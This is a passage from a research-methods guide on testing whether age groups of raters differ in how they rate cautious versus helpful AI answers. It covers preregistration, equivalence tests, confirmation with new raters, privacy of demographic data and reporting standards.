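Once the simulation works, the researchers should preregister the study, which means posting a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data. The plan should state the age bands, the 5-point threshold, the number of raters, the exclusion rules, the model and the single main test. It can list other analyses as exploratory. The researchers can also attach the simulation code, which already contains the analysis and so leaves little room for later choices.

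A plan is useful even when the results are disappointing. Chen and colleagues wrote a time-stamped plan but did not register it publicly. Their main planned test was whether people who said an attribute was important gave more weight to text features meant to represent it. The average effect was 0.09 points, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.25. They found a clearer link when they measured the attributes through other participants' perceptions, but they label that comparison exploratory and list their departures from the plan. Without the plan, a reader might have assumed the clearer result came from the main planned test.

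### Supporting a claim of no important difference

A non-significant gap doesn't show that two groups agree, but an equivalence test can show that any difference is too small to matter. The researchers test whether the data rule out a gap of 5 points or more in one direction, then whether they rule out one of 5 points or more in the other. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. With a standard error of 1.7 points, the age study could end in several ways:

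| Estimated gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | What the researchers can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2.4 to 4.4 | −1.8 to 3.8 | Any gap is smaller than 5 points |
| 3 points | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.2 to 5.8 | The study is inconclusive |
| 6 points | 2.6 to 9.4 | 3.2 to 8.8 | A gap exists, but it may be smaller than 5 points |
| 9 points | 5.6 to 12.4 | 6.2 to 11.8 | A gap exists and is larger than 5 points |

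If the groups were identical, this study would have about a 79% chance of showing that any gap is smaller than 5 points. The version with 50 raters could never show this, because its 90% interval would be more than 14 points wide.

Equivalence on average still leaves room for disagreement about particular questions, which the spread of $w_j$ in the model would reveal.

### Confirmation with new raters

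Suppose the age study finds no overall gap, but the researchers notice a 9-point gap on questions about medicines. They noticed it because it was large, so chance has probably exaggerated it. To test it, they need raters whose answers weren't used to find it. Setting aside half of each rater's answers isn't enough, because if the older raters in the sample happen to be unusually cautious, both halves will reflect that.

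Setting aside half of the *raters* would work, but it would reduce power for the main 5-point comparison from 83% to about 57%. A second study is better if there is money for it. The researchers should make it large enough to detect the smallest gap that matters, rather than the 9-point gap they happened to see. If there is no real gap, the second study has only a 2.5% chance of finding a significant one in the predicted direction.

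Confirmation is a stricter test when it uses new questions and new AI models. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) ran its conversation experiment with GPT-4o and then repeated it with Claude Opus 4.6, keeping 487 and 457 participants after preregistered exclusions. If the age study's second round used the same 240 questions, it could confirm the gap for new people but not for new questions.

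### Age, or something closer to the cause?

Age is the right thing to record if the claim is about age. It is also easy to ask about, and an age band alone reveals little about anyone. But if the developer wants to know who would like more cautious answers, a person's experience might be more useful to record. Someone who has been harmed by bad medical advice may want more warnings at any age.

Asking about that experience means collecting health information, which people may not want to share and which could hurt them if it leaked. Questions about harassment, religion or politics carry similar risks. The risk grows when researchers publish several of a rater's answers together. Age group, gender, five ethnic groups and four yes-or-no experiences make 320 combinations, so among 500 raters, many would be the only person with their combination. Someone who knew a few facts about a rater could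 then find that rater's other answers.

Values are hard to measure well. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that answers to broad questions, such as how important safety is, are poor predictors of which features of a text people reward. Specific requests were better predictors. For example, PRISM participants who asked for shorter responses in other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings. The age study could ask whether people want an assistant to state the usual dose of a medicine or send them to a pharmacist. But that question is so close to the task that it nearly repeats the outcome, so the answers would help predict choices but not explain them. Stated values can also indirectly reveal someone's religion or politics, as can a long record of their choices.

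A sensible compromise is to record everyone's age, ask about one or two experiences named in the study plan, and let people decline to answer without losing pay. Researchers should report the age gap in preferences both with and without adjusting for those experiences, since the adjustment can hide part of a real difference.

### What a paper needs to report

Other researchers can check a claim about a group only if the paper and its data include:

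- the number of people in each group, before and after exclusions, as well as the number of judgments;
- where and when the researchers recruited, what they paid, how they screened people, and the exact wording of the demographic questions;
- the instructions, all the response pairs, and the results of the check on caution and helpfulness;
- every individual answer, with a random code for the rater, the item, the batch, the order and the side of the screen;
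- the registered plan, every departure from it, and the number of comparisons the researchers ran;
- the gap in percentage points or scale points with its interval, beside the standard deviations between raters and between items;
- failed checks and contradictory repeats, separately for each group.

Batch codes are easy to forget. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotations vary, found them in none of the datasets it examined. Without them, an analyst can't tell whether a gap comes from the people or from the set of items they received. Individual answers are the hardest data on the list to publish while protecting privacy, but answers labeled with random rater codes and broad age bands are enough to recompute the main result. The researchers can keep the answers about health or harassment in a restricted file and publish the code that uses them.
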